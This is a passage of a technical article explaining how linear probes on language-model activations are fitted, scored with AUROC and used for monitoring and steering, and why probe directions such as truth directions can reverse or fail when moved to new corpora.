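# Whether Probe Directions Transfer Across Data, and Why Interventions Built on Them Can Fail

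## What a probe measures and how its direction is used

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. The network stays fixed. To test whether a language model's internal activity differs between true and false statements, for example, a researcher runs the model on many of each, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from those numbers alone. A linear probe gives each number a weight, and these weights define a direction in the space of the model's internal states.

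Researchers and developers use these directions to monitor a running model, by measuring how far its internal state lies along one, and to change its behaviour, by pushing the state along or against one. Both uses assume that a direction found on one corpus (a body of examples with its own source, format, topics and labelling rule) means the same thing on another. Changing behaviour also requires that the model's own computation depend on the direction, and a good score on the original corpus doesn't show that either condition holds.

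### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers for each token. These numbers are its activations. Each layer takes in the vectors, does some computation and adds the result back. Because a layer adds to its input and does not replace it, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, the running total has the name "residual stream". If h_ℓ is the vector at one token after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

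h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the token's vector, so the vector after layer 15 is the token's starting vector plus everything the first fifteen layers added.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that nothing in this arrangement singles out the individual coordinates. A model can store a property along any direction, and a single coordinate need not mean anything. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction w with two properties: the dot product w·h roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding w to the activations shifts behaviour to match. A probe tests only the first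 property. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation for some concepts, with known counterexamples.

### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method while studying image classifiers. They intended each probe to test whether information about some factor is present at a given point in the model. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In the image network ResNet-50, their probes' error on held-out images fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

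*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows the steps on a language model. One of its corpora consists of sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", each labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, over the sentences and kept the residual-stream vector after layer 15 at the closing punctuation mark. The position matters because, when they used the last word instead, the largest differences among the vectors sometimes reflected the word itself, so that sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether true or not. They fitted probes on a random 80% of a corpus and kept the remaining 20% for testing.

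Researchers usually fit a probe with logistic regression, which predicts the probability of the positive label as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses the weights w and the offset b that make the predictions match the training labels as closely as possible. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary between the classes, and w is perpendicular to it. The offset moves the boundary without turning it, so the direction is w alone, which researchers usually divide by its length to get a unit vector.

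Rescaling activations before fitting a probe can distort the probe's direction. Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, fit the probe, and then convert the weights back to the original scale. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that this conversion inflates the weights of coordinates that hardly vary. In one pretrained model that Jiang examined, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one.

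A second way to get a direction needs no fitting. The mean difference is the average activation of the positive class minus the average activation of the negative class, μ⁺ − μ⁻. It often points elsewhere than the logistic-regression weights, and Marks and Tegmark explain why. Suppose that truth lies along one direction and that some unrelated property, such as sentence length, lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Variation in length then disturbs the score, so logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the disturbance. The tilted direction classifies better and points less exactly at truth. Length averages out of the mean difference as long as it really is unrelated to the label. (Correcting the mean difference for the covariance of the activations brings back the logistic-regression direction, under idealised assumptions.)

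### Scoring a probe with AUROC

A probe's accuracy depends on the score threshold that separates positive from negative. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, counting ties as half.

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, so here it is 8/9, or about 0.89. Suppose that on a second corpus the same probe gives the true statements 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the false ones 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Only one of the nine pairs is now in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.11. With six examples that could be bad luck, but on a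 large sample it would mean that the probe still separates the classes but ranks them in the wrong order.

In medical statistics, an AUROC below 0.5 usually counts as a mistake. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, advise clinicians who find one to check whether they told the software that high values indicate disease when low values do. Flipping the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.11 into 0.89. Clinicians can make this correction because they have the diagnoses. When a probe is applied to new data, nobody can know that its sign needs flipping without labels from that data. If it does need flipping, a monitor built on the probe will flag the wrong examples until someone collects those labels and corrects it.

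AUROC is also unaffected by some shifts that matter in practice. If every score on the new corpus drops by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold may never go off.

### Reading, steering and ablation

The simplest use of a direction is reading. A monitor computes w·h while the model runs and compares it with a threshold.

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αw, where the size of α sets the strength and its sign determines whether steering adds or subtracts the property. Marks and Tegmark used the probe to set the strength, scaling each direction so that adding it once to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe score as the average activation for true statements.

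Ablation removes an activation's component along the direction. For a unit vector w, it replaces the activation h with h − (w·h)w, which sets the reading w·h to zero. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the reading is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2w and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Steering with α = −2 would give the same result for this h. But for an activation with a reading of −1, steering would still subtract 2w, while ablation would add w.

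Steering moves every example the same way, while ablation lowers positive readings and raises negative ones. Ablation can therefore push two examples from the same corpus in opposite directions, and its average effect on new data depends on the mix of positive and negative readings. Replacing w with −w reverses steering but leaves ablation unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

The fourth use is gating, where a system intervenes only when the probe's reading passes a threshold, for instance by steering the model or sending the conversation to a human reviewer. Such a system can fail because the reading triggers the intervention at the wrong times or because the intervention does not work.

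A reversed reading is a different failure from a reversed effect, in which an intervention moves behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. An AUROC of 0.11 on a corpus shows that the probe ranks the examples mostly in the wrong order, but not how adding the probe direction w will change the model's output there.

### Three claims behind one score

Suppose a probe for false statements reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out examples. People commonly take such a score to support three claims:

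1. The information is decodable from these activations, on this corpus.
2. The same direction decodes it on other data.
3. The model uses the direction in producing its behaviour.

The score bears directly on the first claim, but even there it has to be compared with a baseline. Alain and Bengio found that on images of handwritten digits, random features from an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A powerful enough probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their main task was predicting each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Only a probe that memorises words can do well on the control, so they defined selectivity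 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good if the control column is ignored. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

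Researchers still use the method, choosing controls to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will yield a correct answer when copied into a run that answers directly. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with an average AUROC margin of 0.263 on the Qwen model and 0.284 on the LLaMA model.

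A standard control task cannot rule out that a probe relies on a word correlated with the label. If every false statement in a corpus contains the word "not", a probe that detects "not" will score well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will look highly selective. Only data in which "not" does not predict the label can reveal this.

To test whether a probe's direction transfers, a researcher freezes the probe's weights and scores it on a corpus from a different source. For example, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) fits a probe for the direction of cause and effect on 160 questions about familiar things, then applies it unchanged to questions from another benchmark built from nonsense words, where it scores between 0.844 and 0.913. Familiar vocabulary cannot explain that result, though the result leaves open how the probe would do on ordinary prose. The weights must stay frozen because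 a probe refitted on the second corpus may find a completely different direction, and its success would show only that the information is decodable there too.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, observed that researchers had hardly studied how the choice of probing corpus affects results. Belinkov's main concern was whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers train the probe after the model and on a separate task, so nothing in the procedure connects the probe's success to the model's own predictions. Testing for use requires an intervention, and the early interventions that Belinkov reviewed had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, which improved its performance on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as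 part of speech from the activations and found that a high probe score did not guarantee a large loss in performance.

These early statements were based on models far smaller than today's. Later experiments on large language models test transfer and use directly, and one result from Marks and Tegmark shows that probes with similar accuracy can differ in how well their directions work in interventions. They fitted two truth directions on the city sentences, one by logistic regression and one by the mean difference, and added each to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference 0.77, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements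 about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

Inspecting a probe's weights does not establish what drives the model's answers either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) found that the features best aligned with a truth probe's direction need not be the ones that drive those answers. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. The interventions also need checking, since Jiang finds that ablating a probe's direction can leave the information fully recoverable from the rest of the activation.

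## Why a direction can separate one corpus and mislead on another

A probe's direction depends on where the average activations of the two classes lie in the corpus used to fit it, and on how the activations spread around those averages. Both can differ on another corpus, even when the model and the concept are the same.

### The mean difference and the discriminant

The mean difference, Δμ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, uses only the class averages. The within-class covariance Σ describes how the activations spread around those averages. It is a matrix with a row and a column for each coordinate, computed after subtracting from each activation the mean of its own class. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together.

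Multiplying Δμ by the inverse of Σ gives the discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ. If the coordinates vary independently within each class, this just divides each entry of Δμ by that coordinate's variance, so a coordinate that varies widely counts for less. If they are correlated, the discriminant also uses one coordinate to cancel noise in another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score reaches a higher AUROC. Logistic regression estimates the same direction in that case.

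Activations have thousands of coordinates, often more than the corpus has examples, in which case the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker, who found the best probe and the best steering direction at different places, make Σ invertible by adding a constant λ to every variance. A larger λ weakens the correction for covariance, and for very large λ the resulting direction is the same as that of the mean difference.

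### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered the difference between these two directions before language-model researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against treating a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal s plus the heartbeat d, and another records the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves exactly s, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). The heartbeat electrode gets a weight as large in size as the other's, although none of the signal reaches it. Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter. The signal's pattern is (1, 0), because when s rises by one, the first recording rises by one and the second doesn't change.

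The difference between a filter and a pattern matters for steering because adding them to the data has different effects. Adding the pattern (1, 0) has the same result as raising the signal s by 1. Adding the filter (1, −1), which reads s perfectly, raises the mixed recording by 1 and lowers the heartbeat recording by 1, as if s had risen by 2 and the heartbeat had fallen by 1.

A channel with no information about the label can get the largest weight. In another of their examples, the class means differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the discriminant is proportional to (1, 2) and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The discriminant's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

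Any linear filter w has a matching pattern, which is proportional to Cov(h)w, where Cov(h) is the covariance of all the activations with both classes taken together. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. For the discriminant, the pattern is the mean difference. If a fraction π of the examples is positive, Cov(h) equals Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, and therefore

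Cov(h)Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ.

The bracket is a single number, so the right-hand side points along Δμ.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor made up 60% of the data and the signal 10%. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalties that favour small or sparse weights raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.76, while the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99.

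Language models show a similar gap. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the pattern and the mean difference were almost parallel across 150 probes (median cosine 0.99), but the probe weights had a median cosine with the pattern of only 0.30 on LLaMA and 0.23 on Qwen. The weights also depended more on the training questions. Each probe was fitted five times on overlapping sets of questions, and the two least similar versions of the weights had a median cosine of 0.82 on LLaMA and 0.84 on Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences.

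*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the vector a classifier needs from the displacement an intervention needs. The classifier's vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. The intervention's displacement makes the model treat the feature as having its other value, and it may not be perpendicular to the boundary. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, go further and call adding probe weights to an activation a type mismatch. For example, if someone records a coordinate in units half as large, every activation and displacement doubles along it, but a probe's weight has to halve to give the same score. A probe's weights and a displacement are therefore different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers of the same length.

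The mismatch can cause steering to change unrelated outputs. When Park and colleagues used a probe to steer Gemma-3-4B from base verbs to third-person forms such as "maintains", adding the probe's weights also raised the probability of unrelated tokens such as "to". They derive a different update for the vectors from which a model computes its output probabilities, one that reaches a given probe score with the least change to those probabilities.

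The case for steering with the mean difference is weaker than it may seem, because a pattern contains everything that varies with the label, whatever the reason. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a map for one brain process will also highlight other processes correlated with it, and that data analysis cannot distinguish a natural correlation from one created by the choice of stimuli. Both problems arise in a corpus where true sentences also tend to be, for example, more formal.

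### A worked example with two features

Suppose an activation has just two coordinates. The first is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is a nuisance feature, +3 for formal sentences and −3 for informal ones. Each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 1. In corpus A, 90% of the true sentences are formal and 90% of the false ones are informal. In corpus B, both figures are 10%.

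On A, the second coordinate averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 for true sentences and −2.4 for false ones. The class means are (1, 2.4) and (−1, −2.4), so Δμ = (2, 4.8). Within a class, the first coordinate varies only through noise and has variance 1. The second also varies with formality, which adds 9 − 2.4² = 3.24, for a total variance of 4.24. The coordinates don't vary together within a class, so the discriminant is (2, 4.8/4.24), or about (2, 1.13).

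To get the AUROC of the mean difference, we score each sentence as 2 times the first coordinate plus 4.8 times the second. Without noise, a formal true sentence scores 2 + 14.4 = 16.4 and an informal true one scores 2 − 14.4 = −12.4. A formal false sentence scores 12.4 and an informal false one scores −16.4. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of √(2² + 4.8²) = 5.2, and the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 7.35.

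If we draw one true and one false sentence at random from A, formality agrees with truth in both sentences 81% of the time. In these pairs, the true sentence scores 32.8 points higher on average, a gap much larger than the noise. In 18% of pairs, formality agrees with truth in only one sentence. The true sentence then scores only 4 points higher on average, and it has the higher score about 71% of the time. In the remaining 1%, formality agrees with truth in neither sentence, and the false one scores 24.8 points higher on average and almost always has the higher score. The AUROC is therefore about 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.71 ≈ 0.94. On B, formality agrees with truth in both sentences in only 1% of pairs and in neither in 81%, so the AUROC falls to about 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.71 ≈ 0.14. The table also shows this calculation for the discriminant, for a direction that reads only truth, and for a corpus in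 which formality is unrelated to truth.

| Direction | AUROC on A (90% agreement) | AUROC at 50% agreement | AUROC on B (10% agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth coordinate alone, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference from A, (2, 4.8) | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Discriminant from A, (2, 1.13) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

Testing on held-out examples from A does not reveal the reversal on B. It also ranks the directions misleadingly, because the one that tracks only truth scores lowest on A. Both fitted directions gain a little on A by using formality, but lose far more on B, where formality no longer agrees with truth. The model and the way it encodes truth are the same for both corpora.

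The reversal also doesn't require a corpus as extreme as B. The mean difference starts to rank sentences in the wrong order when agreement between truth and formality falls below about 40%, and the discriminant does so below about 24%. The discriminant's threshold is lower because formality varies within each class of A, and dividing by that variance reduces formality's weight. This correction depends on the sentences in A where truth and formality disagree. If they agreed in every sentence, the labels could not separate them, and the discriminant would be (2, 6).

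The covariance correction helps here, but in the electrode example it produced the vector that was worse for steering. The results differ because the heartbeat is unrelated to the signal and drops out of the mean difference, while formality in corpus A is correlated with the label and stays in. The activations and labels in corpus A aren't enough to tell which part of Δμ is truth and which is formality. Computing the mean difference on corpus B as well would expose the problem. It is (2, −4.8) there, and its cosine with the mean difference from A is −0.70.

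### From reading to steering

The AUROCs above depend on how the features occur together in the corpus. What steering does depends on the model's response. Let F(h) measure the behaviour of interest, for instance the log-odds that the model calls a sentence true. Its gradient g lists how fast F changes with each coordinate of the activation h. Steering along w with a small α then gives

F(h + αw) ≈ F(h) + α(g·w).

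To first order, then, the effect of steering is α(g·w). The reading w·h appears nowhere in it.

Suppose that on corpus A the model treats formality as a mild sign of truth, with g = (1, 0.5). The mean difference, scaled to length 1, is (0.385, 0.923), and steering along it changes the behaviour by (0.385 + 0.462)α, or about +0.85α. If on corpus B the model treats formality as a mild sign of falsehood, with g = (1, −0.5), the same steering changes the behaviour by (0.385 − 0.462)α, or about −0.08α, which is slightly in the wrong direction.

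Scaled to length 1, the discriminant is (0.870, 0.493). Steering along it by α has an effect of about +1.12α on A and +0.62α on B, so steering still works on B even though the discriminant ranks B's sentences mostly in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.33. A direction can also separate a corpus but fail to steer the model on it. If the model had g = (1, −0.5) on corpus A, the mean difference computed from A would still separate that corpus with an AUROC of 0.94, but steering along it would fail there.

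The change in g is an assumption that doesn't follow from the 10% agreement in B. A model might respond to formality the same way everywhere, or not at all, regardless of the correlations in the corpus. With g = (1, 0), both directions would steer B correctly, though less efficiently than a direction along truth alone. The mean difference's steering effect reverses only if the model's response to formality is negative and at least 0.42 times as strong as its response to truth. For the discriminant, the threshold is 1.77 times.

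Labeled activations are generally not enough to determine g. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that recorded activations and outputs determine F only along the directions in which the activations vary. Two models can agree on every recorded example and still respond in opposite ways to a push that leaves the span of those directions. In their data, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering push lay outside that span, partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. Anyone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt.

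### Three routes to a reversed effect

An intervention that worked on one corpus can have the opposite effect on another for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix. The model's sensitivity to the intervention may have changed, the probe's reading may be reversed so that the intervention pushes in the wrong direction, or the mix of examples may have changed.

When g went from (1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5), the sensitivity changed, which reversed the effect of the mean difference on single examples. Better labels or a better threshold for the probe wouldn't help. Computing g on examples from the new corpus would detect such a change, as would steering a few of them and looking at the result.

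A reversed reading does harm when it determines how an example is steered. For example, a system might classify each sentence as true or false, using the mean difference from A with a threshold of zero, and then steer the model towards that answer. It would steer towards the right answer for 90% of the sentences in A but the wrong one for 89% of those in B. The steering itself may still work as designed, perhaps along a separate direction that reliably moves the answer. Labels from B could reveal that the classification is at fault, and reversing the sign of the mean difference could largely correct it. A system that steered every sentence the same way would be unaffected by the reversal.

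A different mix of examples can flip the sign of an intervention's average effect, even if the effect on each example stays the same. Suppose an intervention raises the behaviour by 2 on one type of example and lowers it by 3 on another. If 80% of a corpus is the first type, the average effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = +1. If only 60% is, the average is zero, and at 40% it is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.

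Ablation can easily have opposite effects on different examples, because the change it makes to h depends on the reading, w·h. To first order, its effect on an example is −(w·h)(g·w), the reading times the sensitivity with the sign changed. If g·w = 1 for every example, a reading of −2 gives an effect of +2 and a reading of 3 gives −3. Researchers who report only the average effect over a corpus can't tell this case from a change in the model's sensitivity. They could distinguish the two by reporting the effect for each type of example.

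### Coefficients and interventions in real models

Guo and colleagues examined how often association and intervention disagree in sign on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a learned set of thousands. Researchers often pick directions whose readings correlate with some behaviour and then intervene on them. For each direction and task, such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers, Guo and colleagues compared a probe coefficient with an intervention attribution. The probe coefficient is the slope of a line fitted to the log-probability of the answer against the direction's reading at the last token of the prompt. The intervention attribution is the average of g·w, the first-order effect of a unit push.

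These probes are regressions on one reading at a time, so they are simpler than a classifier with thousands of weights. Both quantities also come from the same prompts, so the comparison is about the gap between reading and steering and does not test transfer between corpora.

For steering, the coefficient minus the attribution splits exactly into two terms. One of them, the Stein residual, arises because a line fitted across examples can have a different slope from the model's response at each example. For example, suppose a single coordinate x is always −1 or 1, and the behaviour is F(x) = x³ − 2x. F is 1 at x = −1 and −1 at x = 1, so the fitted slope is −1. But the gradient, 3x² − 2, is +1 at both points, so a small increase in x raises F.

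The omitted-variable term arises because other features vary with the reading in natural text but stay fixed during the intervention. In corpus A, for example, suppose g = (1, −1), so that raising the truth coordinate alone by 1 raises the behaviour by 1. When the truth coordinate is 1 higher in the corpus, the formality coordinate is on average 1.2 higher, which lowers the behaviour by 1.2. The fitted slope is therefore 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, even though the intervention has a positive effect. On the real models, both terms were comparable in size to the coefficient itself. Ablation adds a third term because the size of its push varies between examples and may correlate with the model's sensitivity.

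The coefficient and the attribution had opposite signs for 22 to 36% of the pairs, depending on the model, but noise alone could explain this. The attribution was typically only 3 to 5% as large as the coefficient, and the estimated coefficients were noisy. When Guo and colleagues simulated a case in which the true coefficient equals the attribution, noise produced opposite signs for 39 to 45% of pairs. Better evidence comes from the pairs for which both quantities differed significantly from zero. Of these, 27 of 141 had opposite signs, as did 22 of 80 in a separate selection of directions with especially large coefficients. The evidence that the two quantities differ in size is stronger, because all 20,000 runs of the simulation gave a larger typical ratio of attribution to coefficient than the real data did.

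A coefficient also depends on which other variables are in the regression. When Guo and colleagues added the direction's readings at neighbouring tokens, the coefficient changed sign for 108 of 361 pairs, while the attribution stayed the same. They fitted all their coefficients within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Otherwise, differences between the groups would typically have made up 63 to 82% of a coefficient, so the coefficient would mostly have reflected which answers and prompt lengths the corpus contained.

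The gradient predicted the effects of interventions much better than the coefficients did. For the 380 pairs chosen for their large coefficients, the gradient gave the right sign for every small steering push and almost exactly the right size, while the coefficients were roughly 130 to 400 times too large. When Guo and colleagues ablated single directions, the gradient had the right sign in 91 to 97% of the cases where ablation had any effect, compared with 17 to 35% for the coefficient. The coefficient's figure is low partly because many of the directions were active only at earlier tokens, so a probe on the last token implied no change, which counted as a miss.

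The first-order formula can be inaccurate for large pushes, because the gradient g changes as the activation moves. When pushes were as large as a direction's highest natural activation, the gradient had the right sign for at least 93% of pairs. When they were five times as large, the predicted effect was off by more than half for 65 to 74% of the pairs in the main selection.

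## Truth probes tested on new kinds of statement

In the worked example, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.14 when the correlation between formality and truth changed. Truth probes on real language models show even sharper reversals, and adding the word "not" can be enough to cause one.

Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that a small neural network trained on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones also worked on subjects absent from its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann soon repeated the experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, adding negated statements, and the classifier failed on them. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) review these early results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* and put the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%.

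Marks and Tegmark built their corpora with this failure in mind. Besides the sentences about cities and Spanish vocabulary, they made negated versions of both sets, two corpora of number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y"), and pairs of city sentences joined by "and" or "or".

### Probable text and true text

A language model learns to predict text, so a truth probe might detect how probable a statement is rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of plain factual statements correlated strongly with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave them, at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish vocabulary. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model rates "France" as the most likely country, so the most likely sentence is false.

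To see how a probe would behave if it detected only likelihood, the researchers fitted one on text that makes no factual claims. Each passage ended in either a model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. The probe classified the Spanish vocabulary statements well but did worse than chance on datasets where more likely statements tended to be false. It may still have detected likelihood correctly on those datasets, since the relation between likelihood and truth had changed. Probes fitted on factual statements and their negations also did well on negated vocabulary statements, so they can't have been detecting likelihood alone.

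A probe could also use wording as a shortcut. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) fitted classifiers on only the words and letter sequences in Marks and Tegmark's statements, then tested them on the same transfers as the published mean-difference probes. The table gives accuracies, where chance is 0.50.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
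| Larger-than and smaller-than | Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish vocabulary | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger-than | Smaller-than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

A probe fitted on number comparisons classifies Spanish translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, even though the two datasets share almost no vocabulary and the wording classifier does no better than chance. This result is hard to explain unless the model represents something common to both datasets.

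Probes fitted on larger-than statements alone did far worse on smaller-than ones. If "ninety-one is larger than fifty-three" is true, the same sentence with "smaller" is false, so any link between the order of the numbers and truth reverses. The wording classifier got every smaller-than statement wrong, and the probe on the 13B model got 93% of them wrong. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, true and false comparisons separate in opposite directions for the two datasets in the 13B model and along a common direction in the 70B model. But accuracy on negated cities was lower in the 70B model (0.37) than in the 13B model (0.75).

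### How "not" reverses a probe

Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may represent "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, as well as truth. A short calculation shows how that would produce a reversal. Suppose that at some layer a sentence's truth shifts the activation by +T or −T along one direction, and the association between city and country shifts it by +A or −A along a perpendicular one. In affirmative sentences truth and association always agree, so the mean difference is (2T, 2A). In negated sentences they always disagree, and the mean difference is (2T, −2A). If we use the affirmative mean difference as a probe, true negated sentences score above false ones on average by

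(2T)(2T) + (2A)(−2A) = 4(T² − A²).

If association is the stronger signal, this gap is negative and the probe ranks negated sentences in the wrong order. If the signals are equally strong, the probe performs at chance, and it transfers only if truth is stronger. Training on negated sentences as well helps because the average of the two mean differences is (2T, 0), so association cancels out, whereas more affirmative sentences wouldn't help because truth and association always match in them. Marks and Tegmark saw this kind of benefit, mostly on negated Spanish vocabulary, when they added negated cities to the training data.

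Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed the reversal through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fitting a separate probe on the city sentences at each of its 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards the probes separated held-out city sentences almost perfectly, but on negated city sentences the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers the reversal had disappeared and the probes transferred well.

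They also compared two directions at each layer. The general direction separates true from false regardless of negation, while the other separates them one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. This fits the calculation, in which a probe gets the labels backwards at first, then performs at chance, and then transfers as truth becomes stronger than association. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

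In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler analyzed layer 12 and proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, made up of a general direction and a negation-dependent one. Poulis and colleagues regard this structure as a stage in a transition across layers, present at that depth but not a general property of the model.

### Larger models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the model, not the probe, caused the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported. They fitted four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, in eight Llama models, and tested each on the negated statements. In Llama-2-7B the probes failed on all six topics. They transferred on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the choice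 of probe made almost no difference.

These counts are generous, because Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also used only one layer per model, the one where the classes differed most relative to the spread within each class. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced in the instruction-tuned version. The count for that model might have been higher a few layers later. If larger models are further through the transition at the chosen layer, some of the apparent effect of size could be an effect of depth. Poulis and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters.

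A control with random weights tests whether the probe itself creates the separation between true and false statements. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted probes on statements about animal classes. On held-out statements from the same topic, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The separation therefore comes from training. The control doesn't show whether the probe reads truth, because a model that had learned only which animals go with which classes would give the same result.

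Bao and colleagues also fitted probes on affirmative and negated statements together and tested them on material less like the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC stayed above 0.5 in every topic on statements joined by "and" or "or", though scores for "or" were lower in three topics. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the probes generally ranked answers better than probes fitted on MMLU itself. On trivia questions, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct, and keeping only the 80% that the probe classified as true raised this modestly, to 64%.

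### Broader training data

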